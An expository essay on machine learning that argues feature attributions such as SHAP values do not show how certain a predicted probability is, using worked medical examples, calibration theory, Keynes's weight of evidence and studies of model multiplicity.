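# Whether feature attributions show how certain a prediction is

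## What a predicted probability and a feature attribution say

A predictive model takes the recorded features of a case, such as a patient's age, smoking history and scan result, and returns a number, often the probability of some outcome. Many of the best-performing models are too complex for anyone to see why a case got a particular number, so developers often provide a feature attribution with the prediction. The attribution gives each feature a number for how much it moved that prediction away from a reference prediction. Someone acting on the prediction may also need to know how well supported it is, and an attribution may not help with that.

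In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (third edition, 2025), Christoph Molnar asks whether a model that predicts a 4% probability of cancer for two patients with different feature values is equally certain about both. He considers an explanation that includes the model's certainty very useful, but he offers no method for producing one, and he warns that it is not clear how to measure every property by which people judge explanations.

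Certainty is one of the properties of explanations that Molnar lists, following *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018). The list also includes fidelity (how closely the explanation approximates the model's prediction), stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations) and novelty (whether the explanation shows that a case lies far from the training data). Novelty and certainty overlap, because a model trained on few cases like the present one is more likely to be wrong about it. High fidelity and stability don't show that a prediction is certain, because an explanation can reproduce the prediction exactly, and hardly change from one patient to a similar one, whether the 4% comes from thousands of comparable patients or from a handful.

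Robnik-Šikonja's research group in Ljubljana had already paired explanation with reliability. In *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013) argued that users need both an explanation of each prediction and an estimate of its reliability if they are to accept it. To explain a prediction, they divided the difference between it and the model's average prediction among the features, using only the inputs and outputs of the finished model. To estimate reliability, they used the training data. One of their estimators trains 50 models on resampled data and measures how much their predictions vary. Another averages the errors that local models make on the new case's nearest neighbours, leaving out each neighbour in turn. A third measures how densely the training cases lie around the new one. None of these estimators uses the feature contributions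 as an input. The group provided both explanations and reliability estimates in a project with the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana, which used data from 1,023 patients to predict the recurrence of breast cancer over the following 20 years.

### Probability, calibration and true risk

A probabilistic classifier assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For a yes/no outcome, one number p is enough. Any function that returns such numbers counts as a probabilistic classifier, so p need not match how often the outcome happens.

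Calibration is the usual check on a predicted probability. A model is calibrated if, among cases given the score p, a fraction p have the outcome. The true risk of a case is the frequency of the outcome in a narrower group, all cases with exactly the same feature values. If a model scores 1,000 patients at 4%, for example, 500 of them might have a true risk of 1% and the other 500 a true risk of 7%. About 5 patients in the low-risk half and 35 in the high-risk half will have cancer, 40 in all, so the model is calibrated at this score even though no patient has a true risk of 4%. The error that comes from giving one score to cases whose true risks differ is called grouping loss. True risk also depends on which features the model receives. If the hospital adds a blood test to the record, patients who used to share all their feature values may have different test results, and their true risks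 can then differ too.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the true risk is known. Even someone who knew a patient's true risk of cancer would not know whether the patient has it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true risk itself, which more data or a better model could reduce. For example, 1 of 25 patients with a certain profile had cancer in one clinic, and 100 of 2,500 patients with a different profile had it in another. Both rates are 4%, but an exact 95% interval for the risk runs from about 0.1% to 20% in the small group and from about 3.3% to 4.8% in the large one. If the true risk is 4% in both groups, the aleatoric uncertainty is the same and only the epistemic uncertainty differs. Molnar's two patients could differ in the same way. One way to express this difference is the effective sample size, the number of similar past cases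 whose average outcome would be as precise as the model's prediction.

Kononenko and colleagues drew a related line for models that predict a quantity. They wrote the error of a prediction as the sum of two parts: the distance between the model's estimate and the true underlying function, and the noise in the individual observation. Assuming that the parts are independent, the variances add:

σ² = σ²(model) + σ²(data)

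The match with epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is rough. Kononenko and colleagues counted the uneven spread of training examples as part of data noise, but by the definitions above, a shortage of examples in one region is epistemic, because collecting more of them would reduce it. They also recommended prediction intervals, which should cover the observed value, over confidence intervals, which should cover the underlying function. In a comparison on 36 datasets, methods that estimate the two variances separately produced the widest prediction intervals, some wide enough to enclose every test case. Prediction intervals are less suitable for a yes/no outcome, which can only be 0 or 1. A doctor learns very little from an interval around that outcome, and the useful interval is the one around the risk. In what follows, an uncertainty interval is a range of plausible values for a case's risk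 or for an attribution.

### Log-odds and SHAP values

Attributions can use the probability scale or the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)). A logistic model adds up its inputs in log-odds and converts the total into a probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 4% has log-odds of about −3.18. The same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a patient's probability from 4% to about 10%, but from 50% to about 73%.

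*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) starts with an easily calculated example. A naive Bayes model, which treats the features as independent within each class, predicts whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. The prior probability of survival is 32%, and the model predicts 67% for one passenger. Taking logarithms gives each feature value its own term. Being a woman raised this passenger's predicted chances, travelling third class lowered them, and being an adult lowered them slightly.

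Most models cannot be split into a separate contribution from each feature, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. Some earlier methods hid one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how this fails with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either input leaves the result at 1, so both inputs appear to contribute nothing. They instead considered every subset of the features, and proved that the resulting contributions are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payout among players who earned it together. If each hidden input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average result with both hidden is 3/4, and each input receives 1/8, half the difference between 3/4 and the actual result of 1. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also builds on Shapley values.

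The calculation is easiest to follow as a procedure over orderings. Reveal the patient's feature values one at a time, in some order, and note how much the average prediction changes at each step. Features not yet revealed take values drawn from a reference set of other cases. Repeat this for every order and average the changes for each feature. With n features, and with v(S) for the average prediction when only the features in the set S are revealed, the contribution of feature j is

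φ(j) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orderings, of [v(features before j, and j) − v(features before j)]

Suppose that a patient is 71 years old, smokes and has a clean scan, and that the model's prediction is 4%. The average prediction over the reference set is 3%. Revealing one feature alone gives 5% for age, 4% for smoking and 2% for the scan. Age and smoking together give 7%, age and scan 3%, smoking and scan 2%. Three features have six orderings, and the changes, in percentage points, are these:

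| Order of revealing | Age | Smoking | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, smoking, scan | +2 | +2 | −3 |
| Age, scan, smoking | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Smoking, age, scan | +3 | +1 | −3 |
| Smoking, scan, age | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Scan, age, smoking | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Scan, smoking, age | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +2 | +1 | −2 |

The base value is the model's average output over the reference set, here 3%. A case's SHAP values always sum to its prediction minus the base value. Here they sum to 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 point, which added to 3% gives the prediction of 4%. The rule holds because the steps within each ordering lead from 3% to 4%, and averaging over the orderings preserves the total. Smoking adds two points, one point or nothing, depending on which features the procedure has revealed before it. That spread comes from interactions between features in the model, not from uncertainty about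 the patient's risk.

A linear model doesn't require averaging over orderings. Each contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value, and the same formula works for a logistic model on the log-odds scale. For other models, the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so software usually samples. It picks a random ordering and a random reference case, computes one change in the prediction, and repeats. In *Shapley Values*, another chapter of the textbook, Molnar cautions that fewer repetitions save time but make the estimate more variable.

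Molnar also shows how much a feature attribution depends on the reference set. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) gives one penguin a 21% probability of being female, compared with an average of 51% for all penguins in the data. When he restricts the comparison to penguins of the same species, body weight becomes the main reason for the low probability, although the model and its prediction are unchanged.

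LIME, another common method, varies the case's inputs, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them that holds only near the case. The attribution is the simple model's weights, which may not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

### Three questions in the word "certainty"

Writers on explanation do not agree on what certainty means. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) stays close to Molnar's sense but adds that an explanation can convey uncertainty only if the underlying system has a measure of it. In *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019), certainty is a value that comes with the explanation, much as a class probability comes with a prediction. *GraphSVX* (2021), which applies Shapley values to neural networks for graph data,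 starts from Molnar's wording but equates certainty with decomposability, meaning whether the explanation breaks the prediction down into parts. The three-feature example above fully meets that standard, and would still do so if the 4% were based on 25 patients. A later survey, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), sorts almost all the mathematically definable properties of explanations under robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity, with no separate heading for certainty.

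Some of this confusion goes away once the word gives way to three plainer questions, which stay separate from here on.

A predicted probability estimates how likely the outcome is, and the estimate is better the closer it is to the case's true risk. A prediction of 99% is "certain" only in the sense that the estimated likelihood is high.

The question about Molnar's two patients is how well that likelihood is known, which concerns epistemic uncertainty. This can be very different from uncertainty about the outcome. When a 50% risk is estimated from many thousands of similar patients, the risk is known to within about a percentage point, but the outcome is still highly uncertain. In the 1-in-25 record above, by contrast, the outcome is probably "no cancer", but the risk could be near zero or near 20%.

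*Properties of Explanations*, in Molnar's third edition, notes that an explanation may itself be estimated from data and so have its own uncertainty. A SHAP value can change from one run to the next if too few orderings are sampled. When features are correlated, the procedure also feeds the model combinations of values that never occur in a real patient and are unlike any case in its training data. Neither problem needs to affect the prediction. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, treats the correctness of an explanation as independent of the correctness of the prediction, though he adds that in experiments more accurate models have also given better explanations. Even a perfectly computed attribution can therefore accompany a badly wrong risk estimate.

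## Whether attributions reveal how certain a prediction is

SHAP calculates a patient's attributions from the fitted model, the patient's feature values and a reference set. The formula does not include the number of cases used to fit the model. Suppose one hospital fits a logistic model to 500 patients, another fits the same kind of model to 40,000, and both get the same coefficients. With the same reference set, the two models give every patient identical attributions. But the coefficients from the 500 patients are far less certain. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so if the patients are otherwise similar, the standard errors from 500 cases are about nine times as large as those from 40,000.

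An exact match between the coefficients would be a coincidence, but it is possible, which is enough for the argument. If attributions showed how certain a prediction is, predictions with identical attributions would have to be equally certain, and here they aren't. Sampling the orderings at random doesn't change this, because the variation it causes depends on the number of orderings and reference cases sampled, not on the number of training cases.

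The two models have to be the same function, and matching predictions don't guarantee that. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models with equivalent predictions often disagree in their attributions when they belong to different classes, such as trees and linear models. In a test that held the training data fixed, attributions within a class agreed perfectly (correlation 1.000), though the study also found disagreement among neural networks. Two real models fitted to 500 and 40,000 cases would therefore probably give somewhat different attributions, but a doctor with only one of the charts still couldn't tell which hospital it came from.

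*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attribution methods as deterministic functions of the model and the input. The model is only one of many that training might have produced, and how attributions should represent that uncertainty remains an open problem.

### Two patients with the same 4%

Suppose a logistic model predicts cancer from a laboratory value, age and body-mass index, each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The base value on the log-odds scale is −3.178, which corresponds to a probability of 4%. Each attribution is the feature's coefficient times the patient's distance from the mean. Patient A is average on all three features. Patient B has a laboratory value 4 standard deviations above the mean, which doctors rarely see, but is below average in age and body-mass index.

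| Feature | Coefficient | A: distance from mean | A: attribution | B: distance from mean | B: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory value | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| Age | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Body-mass index | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | | 0 | | 0 |

Both sums are 0, so both patients stay at the base value and get a prediction of 4%.

The charts correctly show how the model arrived at each number. For B, decreases for age and body-mass index cancel out a large increase for the laboratory value. The chart also gives the reader a good reason to ask about the laboratory coefficient, because B's prediction depends on it and A's doesn't. If the coefficient were 0.25 instead of 0.5, B's risk would be about 1.5%, and if it were 0.75, about 10%. A's risk would stay at 4%. But the charts don't show how plausible those other coefficients are. They might be well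 within the margin of error for a model fitted to 500 cases and far outside it for one fitted to 40,000. An uncertainty interval for B's risk requires information about the fit, which the chart doesn't contain.

The length of a bar also doesn't reliably show how unusual the patient is. The same +2.0 could come from a coefficient of 2.0 and an ordinary value, one standard deviation above the mean. A patient with an extreme value can have no bar if the feature's coefficient is 0. Developers with few cases often use fitting methods that shrink coefficients towards 0, so short bars can also result from scarce data.

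Many charts print the feature's value next to its bar, and a doctor who knows the normal range may notice that B's laboratory value is unusual. A plain list of B's test results would show this just as well. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, argue that explanations of this kind describe the model, so they are more relevant where training data are plentiful. They also note that attribution scores often ignore how uncertain the individual prediction is.

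### The same model on two scales

Moving from log-odds to probabilities changes the bars. Suppose that the reference set for patients A and B is a large population in which the three features are independent and normally distributed. The average log-odds is still −3.178, but the average probability is about 7.0%, because patients with high risks pull the average up more than patients with low risks pull it down. Both patients are now about 3 points below the base value, and their SHAP values have to add up to that difference:

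| Feature | A: log-odds | A: percentage points | B: log-odds | B: percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory value | 0 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +11.7 |
| Age | 0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −11.2 |
| Body-mass index | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −3.4 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 0 | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

Patient A had no bars on the log-odds scale but now has three negative ones, despite being average on every feature. Patient B's age bar was three-quarters as long as the laboratory bar and is now almost the same length. Both charts are correct, since one compares the patient with the average log-odds and the other with the average risk. But a reader who takes an empty chart to mean a safe, typical case would reach a different conclusion about A depending on which scale the software is set to use.

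Attribution software may use different scales for different models. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) computed SHAP values for seven kinds of classifier. The explainers returned log-odds for logistic regression and XGBoost (a method that combines many small decision trees) and probabilities for the rest. Because the raw values were not comparable, the study converted each model's attributions to shares of that model's total. Anyone who reports an attribution should state its scale and base value.

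### Attributions as clues to errors

Attributions can correlate with something that determines how certain a prediction is, even though they don't determine it themselves. For example, a model that relies on the wrong features may make more mistakes, and its attributions may show that reliance. Researchers have tried to use such signals in several ways.

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj et al., 2019) proposes a confidence score that needs only the trained model, without training data or a second model. The method divides each attribution by the feature's value, which under the paper's assumptions approximates how sensitive the output is to that feature. It then makes copies of the input with some features reset to a baseline value, most often those the output is most sensitive to. The score is the fraction of copies for which the model still predicts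 the same class. For a network trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST, 70% of digit images scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of clothing images and 26% of images from another collection the network was not trained on. The score was also lower for images altered to fool the network.

The attributions in this method only decide which altered copies to try. The confidence score comes from the model's answers to those copies, so the original chart doesn't show it. The argument from identical functions still applies, because the two hospitals' models would answer every copy in the same way. The method also gives patients A and B the same score. The change that raises B's risk most is resetting age and body-mass index to the average, which brings the risk to about 24%. A classifier with a threshold of 50% would still predict "no cancer", so every copy agrees with the original and B gets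 the highest possible score. A's features are already at the baseline, so resetting them changes nothing and A gets the highest score too. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the method assumes accurate attributions, which developers would have to justify, and that most systems would probably also need a separate check on the environment.

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, used the attributions themselves as data. They took a language model trained to answer questions about passages in SQuAD, a standard dataset, and applied it to three new datasets where it made more mistakes. For each answer they computed how much each word contributed, then added up the contributions by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. A second model, which they called a calibrator, learned from 500 labelled examples to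 predict whether an answer was right. (This is a different task from calibration as defined earlier, as Ye and Durrett acknowledge.)

They compared this calibrator with one that had the same other inputs but no attributions. They measured answer quality when the system answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible share of questions and scored out of 100. On SQuAD-Adv, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage, attributions from LIME raised the score from 77.4 to 83.9. They raised it much less on the more natural datasets, from 77.6 to 78.7 on TriviaQA and from 76.6 to 78.2 on HotpotQA. SHAP values helped slightly less than LIME on all three.

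The calibrator did not always transfer well to other datasets. After training on SQuAD-Adv, it scored 72.9 on TriviaQA, below the 76.7 that the language model's own probabilities achieved without a calibrator. Transfer to SQuAD-Adv also failed. Transfer between TriviaQA and HotpotQA worked in both directions, with gains of just over one point. A pattern of attributions that indicates a mistake in one dataset may therefore be a poor sign of mistakes in another, and a user would need labelled cases from the new setting to find out.

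Follow-up work on language models has mostly changed how attributions are used. *CATfOOD* (2023) reused the SHAP version of the calibrator and added explanation methods that use the model's internals, as well as information about the meaning of the important words. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (2022) used attributions during training to correct the model's confidence directly.

A test on tabular data is closer to the medical case. Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a second model to predict when a classifier of network traffic was wrong. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random error as more uncertain than a random correct prediction, where 0.5 is guessing. On the first of two datasets, the second model reached 0.925 with SHAP values among its inputs and 0.923 with class probabilities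 instead. On the other dataset, both versions reached 0.924. Using only the gap between the two highest class probabilities gave 0.895 on the first dataset and 0.911 on the second. Most of the gain came from training a second model on labelled errors, and the attributions added almost nothing. They helped more with types of attack missing from the training data. On the second dataset, the version with SHAP values scored 0.938 at detecting these attacks, against 0.921 with class probabilities.

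*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) combined attributions with a measure of how unfamiliar a case is. Its system learns from the training data to reconstruct a patient's features from a compressed version. Poor reconstruction suggests that the patient is unlike the training cases, and the method gives more weight to reconstruction errors in features with large attributions. The reconstruction provides the information about the training data, and the attributions only weight it.

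On a lung cancer dataset, their estimate scored 0.835 at ranking errors above correct predictions, compared with 0.814 for predictive entropy, but their scores overlapped widely across repeated runs. On a colorectal cancer dataset, both scored 0.812, and predictive entropy correlated better with the size of the model's errors (0.703 against 0.602). For a yes/no outcome, predictive entropy depends only on the probability, so it always gives patients A and B the same value. Because it still does this well, the test is a poor way to find out whether another measure can tell the two patients apart.

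This problem affects any method that learns to predict errors. If A and B both have a true risk of 4%, "no cancer" is correct for 96% of patients like either one. A perfect predictor of errors would give both the same score, even if the original model was trained on few patients like B. An error predictor could help where the model's probabilities are wrong for a recognisable group, for instance if patients with very high laboratory values actually have a risk of 15%. But to learn this, it would need the outcomes of many such patients, who are rare.

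A learned link between attributions and errors is therefore compatible with the argument from identical functions. The calibrator also uses labelled cases, which together with the attributions can reveal something that the attributions alone do not. Someone looking at a single chart has no such cases to compare it with. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. SHAP assigned a larger share of its attributions to real features, rather than to added noise, where epistemic uncertainty was low, but outside such an experiment nobody knows which features are noise.

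### Predictions for altered cases

Attributions also depend on probabilities that the reader never sees. To compute B's laboratory bar on the probability scale, the procedure runs the model on inputs that combine B's laboratory value with other people's age and body-mass index. The average prediction for these inputs is about 28%. The training data may contain hardly any patients with such combinations, and if the 28% is wrong, the bar is wrong too, even if B's own 4% is right. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) observed that many attribution methods rely on the model's confidence, so the quality of their explanations depends on how reliable that confidence is.

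In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (November 2025), Decker, Tresp and Buettner measured how reliable these hidden predictions are. They replaced some of each case's features with average values for tabular data, or with black or blurred regions for images, and checked how well calibrated the model's output was on the altered cases. They measured calibration error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model, and used at least 5,000 unseen cases for each estimate.

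For two types of neural network on four tabular datasets, the largest error across the different amounts of alteration ranged from 0.012 to 0.863. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's outputs by a single number before they are converted into probabilities. That number is chosen to improve calibration on unaltered cases. Temperature scaling increased the largest error in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset. On credit data, for example, one network's largest error rose from 0.476 to 0.596. A model can therefore pass a calibration check on real patients and still give poor probabilities for the altered ones used to compute its attributions.

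Decker and colleagues proposed dividing alterations into ranges by the share of features replaced, and choosing a separate number for each range. They altered each of 200 validation cases in 10 ways per range. This reduced the largest error in all eight combinations, by 7% to 92%, and brought it down to 0.053 in the credit example. The method preserves the order in which the model ranks the classes, but it can change the probabilities, including the one the attribution is supposed to explain, so anyone who uses it should show the recalibrated probability next to the recalibrated bars.

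There is some evidence that recalibration also improves the attributions. On electricity price data, removing the three highest-ranked features and retraining the network increased its loss by 33% when the ranking came from the recalibrated network, and by 24% when it came from the original. The recalibrated ranking therefore better identified the features that mattered for performance. For image classifiers, recalibration also made attributions change less when the researchers made tiny changes to the input. With black replacement regions and SHAP values, the average change for one network fell from 1.465 to 1.125. Neither test checks whether the attributions for an individual patient are right.

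Decker and colleagues also derived a bound for individual explanations. Let φ(j) be the actual attribution of feature j, φ*(j) the attribution under perfect calibration, d the number of features, and CE the largest calibration error across all sets of altered features. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) × the sum, over all features, of [φ(j) − φ*(j)]² ≤ 2 × CE + √(8 ln(1/δ))

The bound formally links calibration to attributions, but it is too loose to be useful in practice. At 95% probability, the last term alone is about 4.9. SHAP values on the probability scale lie between −1 and 1, so the left side can never exceed 4, and the bound does not rule out any values even for a perfectly calibrated model.

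Recalibration doesn't solve the problem of the two patients either. It applies the same correction to every case with the same share of altered features, so A and B, who start with the same probability, also end with the same one. Their bars may become more accurate, but if the fitted model and the correction stayed the same, the bars would not depend on whether the training data had contained three patients like B or three thousand.

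## What can differ behind equal probabilities

Two patients with the same 4% prediction can differ in several largely unrelated ways. For example, one may resemble very few past patients, or may have a test result that the software filled in. It helps to decide which difference matters before choosing a method, because a method that detects one can miss another.

### The balance of evidence and its weight

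The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a probability from its weight in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*. He wrote that a probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes wasn't sure how much importance to attach to this.

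Suppose that 2 of 50 patients with one profile had cancer, as did 400 of 10,000 with another. The balance is 4% in both groups, but the standard error of the rate, √(p(1−p)/n), is 2.8 percentage points in the small group and 0.2 in the large one. Keynes accepted this kind of error as a practical guide to weight but not as its definition, since more evidence can also make an estimate less precise. For example, if an audit finds that some of the 10,000 outcomes were recorded incorrectly, the doctor knows more than before but should widen the interval around the estimate.

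In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the weight of evidence creates a paradox for anyone who treats probability as a degree of rational belief. Someone who knows nothing about a penny gives heads a probability of 1/2. After a million tosses with almost exactly half heads, the probability is still 1/2. Popper concluded that, on this theory, a million observations are irrelevant to the belief. Stigler (2024), who recounts the argument in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, answers that the belief was always a distribution over possible values for the coin's bias rather than a single number. The tosses leave the distribution's mean at 1/2 but concentrate it tightly around that value.

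The statistician Jimmie Savage gave Popper a concrete test in a letter that year. For the well-tested penny, the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4. For the unknown penny it is higher, because a first head is some evidence that the coin favours heads. The same applies to the two groups of patients. The next patient in either group has a 4% chance of cancer, but the chance that the next two both have it is 0.16% in the large group and about 0.24% in the small one, if the small group's standard error describes the spread of plausible risks. The difference in weight therefore has observable consequences, though not for a single patient.

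The philosopher James Joyce argued in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) that weight shows in how stable a probability is when more data arrive. If 5 of the next 50 patients in each group have cancer, the rate in the small group rises from 4% to 7%, while the rate in the large group stays at 4.0%. Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, instead measures weight by how imprecise the probability is, and uses this measure to answer Popper. All these replies add something to the single number. Popper was right that the number can't express weight by itself, and neither can a "4%" shown alone on a screen.

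### Five differences and where to look for them

| Difference | Where it shows | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Few similar past cases | Few training cases near this one | More cases of this kind |
| One score for unlike cases | Different outcome rates among cases with the same score | A model that separates them |
| Strong contributions that cancel | Long bars in opposite directions | A check on how common the profile is |
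| Equally accurate models that disagree | Different scores for the same case | More data, or a reason to prefer one model |
| Missing inputs that the software filled in | Gaps in the original record | Measuring the input |

The last column can guide the choice. If a clinic can order a missing test but can't recruit more patients, it should first find out which predictions depend on filled-in values. A developer who is still choosing a model will get more from comparing scores across models.

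**Few similar past cases.** Patient B from the earlier example has a laboratory value 4 standard deviations above the mean. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 1 patient in 32,000 has one that high. On average, a hospital with 40,000 training cases would have about one such patient, while a hospital with 500 would probably have none. Models trained at either hospital can still give B a 4% risk by applying a formula learned from more ordinary patients, but hardly any outcomes confirm that the formula works for values this extreme.

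Counting the training cases near B would reveal the problem, but someone has to decide what "near" means. Twenty yes/no features can combine into more than a million profiles, so most profiles match none of the 40,000 patients. Requiring a match on every feature would flag almost everyone, while a looser match could ignore a feature that matters.

**One score for unlike cases.** A score based on a large group of patients may not fit each of them. If the group of 10,000 is an even mix of true risks of 1% and 7%, like the patients in the earlier calibration example, the score's standard error is still about 0.2 points. But that measures the uncertainty in the group's average of 4%, which is 3 points away from every patient's true risk. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) explains that a group's risk is the mean of its members' risks, and that the outcomes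 in a sample can't fully determine those individual risks.

To look for this problem, an analyst can take patients with the same score, split them by a recorded feature such as smoking, and compare the outcome rates. Grouping loss measures the differences. If the risks differ because of something nobody recorded, this check can't detect the difference, and only a new feature could separate the patients.

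### Strong contributions that cancel

Patient B's chart has bars of +2.0, −1.5 and −0.5, and patient A's has none. B's long bars in opposite directions don't necessarily mean that the prediction is uncertain. For example, older people who have never smoked have a higher predicted risk because of their age and a lower one because they don't smoke, but any large study contains thousands of them, so their risk may be very well known.

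Long bars do carry a danger, because an error in a coefficient counts for more when the patient is far from the mean. But the errors can cancel as well. Suppose a logistic model has two standardised features, each with a coefficient of 1 and a standard error of 0.2. A patient is 2 standard deviations above the mean on one feature and 2 below on the other, so the contributions are +2 and −2. If r is the correlation between the errors in the two coefficients, the variance of the patient's total is

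2² × 0.2² + 2² × 0.2² − 2 × 2 × 2 × r × 0.2² = 0.32 × (1 − r)

In a linear regression with two features, r is the negative of the correlation between the features. This is roughly true in a logistic regression too. If the two features usually move in opposite directions, many patients have this profile, and r is positive, so the errors mostly cancel. The errors add up if the features usually move together, but then hardly any patients have this profile.

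| Correlation between the features | Patients with this profile | Standard error (log-odds) | 95% interval around 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | Fairly common | 0.18 | 3% to 6% |
| 0 | Uncommon | 0.57 | 1% to 11% |
| +0.9 | Almost unknown | 0.78 | 1% to 16% |

The chart and the standard errors of the individual coefficients are identical in all three rows. The intervals treat the base value as exactly known. The last interval also assumes that the formula holds for a patient unlike any in the data, so it is probably too narrow.

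An empty chart can mislead in the opposite direction. If a model was trained on patients aged about 30 from one clinic and about 80 from another, the average age may be 55. A 55-year-old would then have no bar for age, although the training data included nobody of that age.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

A developer chooses which inputs to include, what form the model takes and how to handle missing data. Two reasonable developers may build models that perform equally well overall but give the same patient different risk estimates.

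Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, measured how much this matters for cardiovascular disease. Doctors in England used the QRISK2 model to decide whom to offer statins, with a threshold of 10% risk over ten years. Pate and colleagues used the records of 3,855,660 patients to build models with the same inputs as QRISK2, and then with additional ones. (Their abstract gives 3,792,474, but that is their estimate of how many people in England a change of model would reclassify.) They then scored 200,000 women and 200,000 men whose records they had not used to fit the models.

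The other models gave these scores to women whom model A placed between 9% and 10%. The ranges leave out the lowest and highest 2.5% of women. Harrell's C is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk develops the disease sooner.

| Model | Change from the model before | Scores for these women | Harrell's C (all women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inputs of QRISK2 | 9–10%, by selection | 0.86 |
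| B | Adds the inputs of its successor, QRISK3 | 8.0–13.5% | 0.87 |
| C | Adds alcohol abuse, anxiety, an enlarged heart, and recent medical records and prescriptions | 7.7–16.1% | 0.87 |
| D | Adds the calendar date | 4.9–15.0% | 0.87 |
| E | Adds the region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 0.87 |
| F | Same formula as E, but fills in missing values differently | 4.4–16.3% | 0.87 |

Model A's own 95% interval for these women ran from 9.1% to 9.9% on average, about one-fifteenth as wide as the range of scores from model F. The interval is narrow because it includes only the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients, treating the inputs and the formula as fixed. The results for men were similar, with scores from 4.6% to 15.8% under model F.

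The choice of model would change many treatment decisions. Model F moved 29% of the women in this group to the 10% threshold or above. Among those whom model A had placed between 10% and 11%, it moved 57% below the threshold. Applied to the population of England in 2016, model F would move about 3.8 million people below the threshold, or 57% of everyone model A placed above it.

Most of this shift comes from the calendar date. Cardiovascular disease became about 4% less common each year during the study, and model A doesn't account for this, so its scores for patients assessed in 2016 were probably too high. The two models were almost equally accurate by the usual measure, but there was still a good reason to prefer one that included the trend.

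The range from 4.4% to 16.3% therefore shows how differently model F scores women whom model A scores nearly alike. It is not an uncertainty interval for any one woman. Some of the spread arises because model A gives unlike women similar scores, and the extra inputs in model F help to separate them. Pate and colleagues also suspected that some of the small gains in performance came from overfitting. But their records didn't include diet or exercise, and they expected the uncertainty to be larger than they could measure.

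Isolating disagreement between models requires keeping the inputs the same. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks on five collections of medical images. For each combination of images and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, only two networks were significantly less accurate than the most accurate one in their set. Yet the share of images on which the 50 networks didn't all agree on the diagnosis ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

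The 50% should be read with caution, because one dissenting network is enough to make an image count as unstable. For another design on breast ultrasound, accuracy varied by up to 16% among networks that the test did not distinguish, so some of the disagreement may come from networks that really were worse. The study also counted diagnoses rather than probabilities. If one network gave a patient 4% and another 12%, the difference would not show up in the count if both diagnosed "no cancer".

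The networks disagreed less often when accuracy improved. On two of the collections, a larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images with a unanimous diagnosis rose by 9.9 points on one and 12.8 on the other. On the remaining three, neither accuracy nor agreement changed much. But agreement doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right, because on some images all 50 networks made the same mistake.

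The severity of this problem varies by field. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that many similarly accurate models for predicting reoffending, even with different coefficients, can agree about individuals much more often than the worst-case bound guarantees. Their attributions may still differ, so a disagreement between two attribution charts doesn't by itself show that the predicted risk is uncertain.

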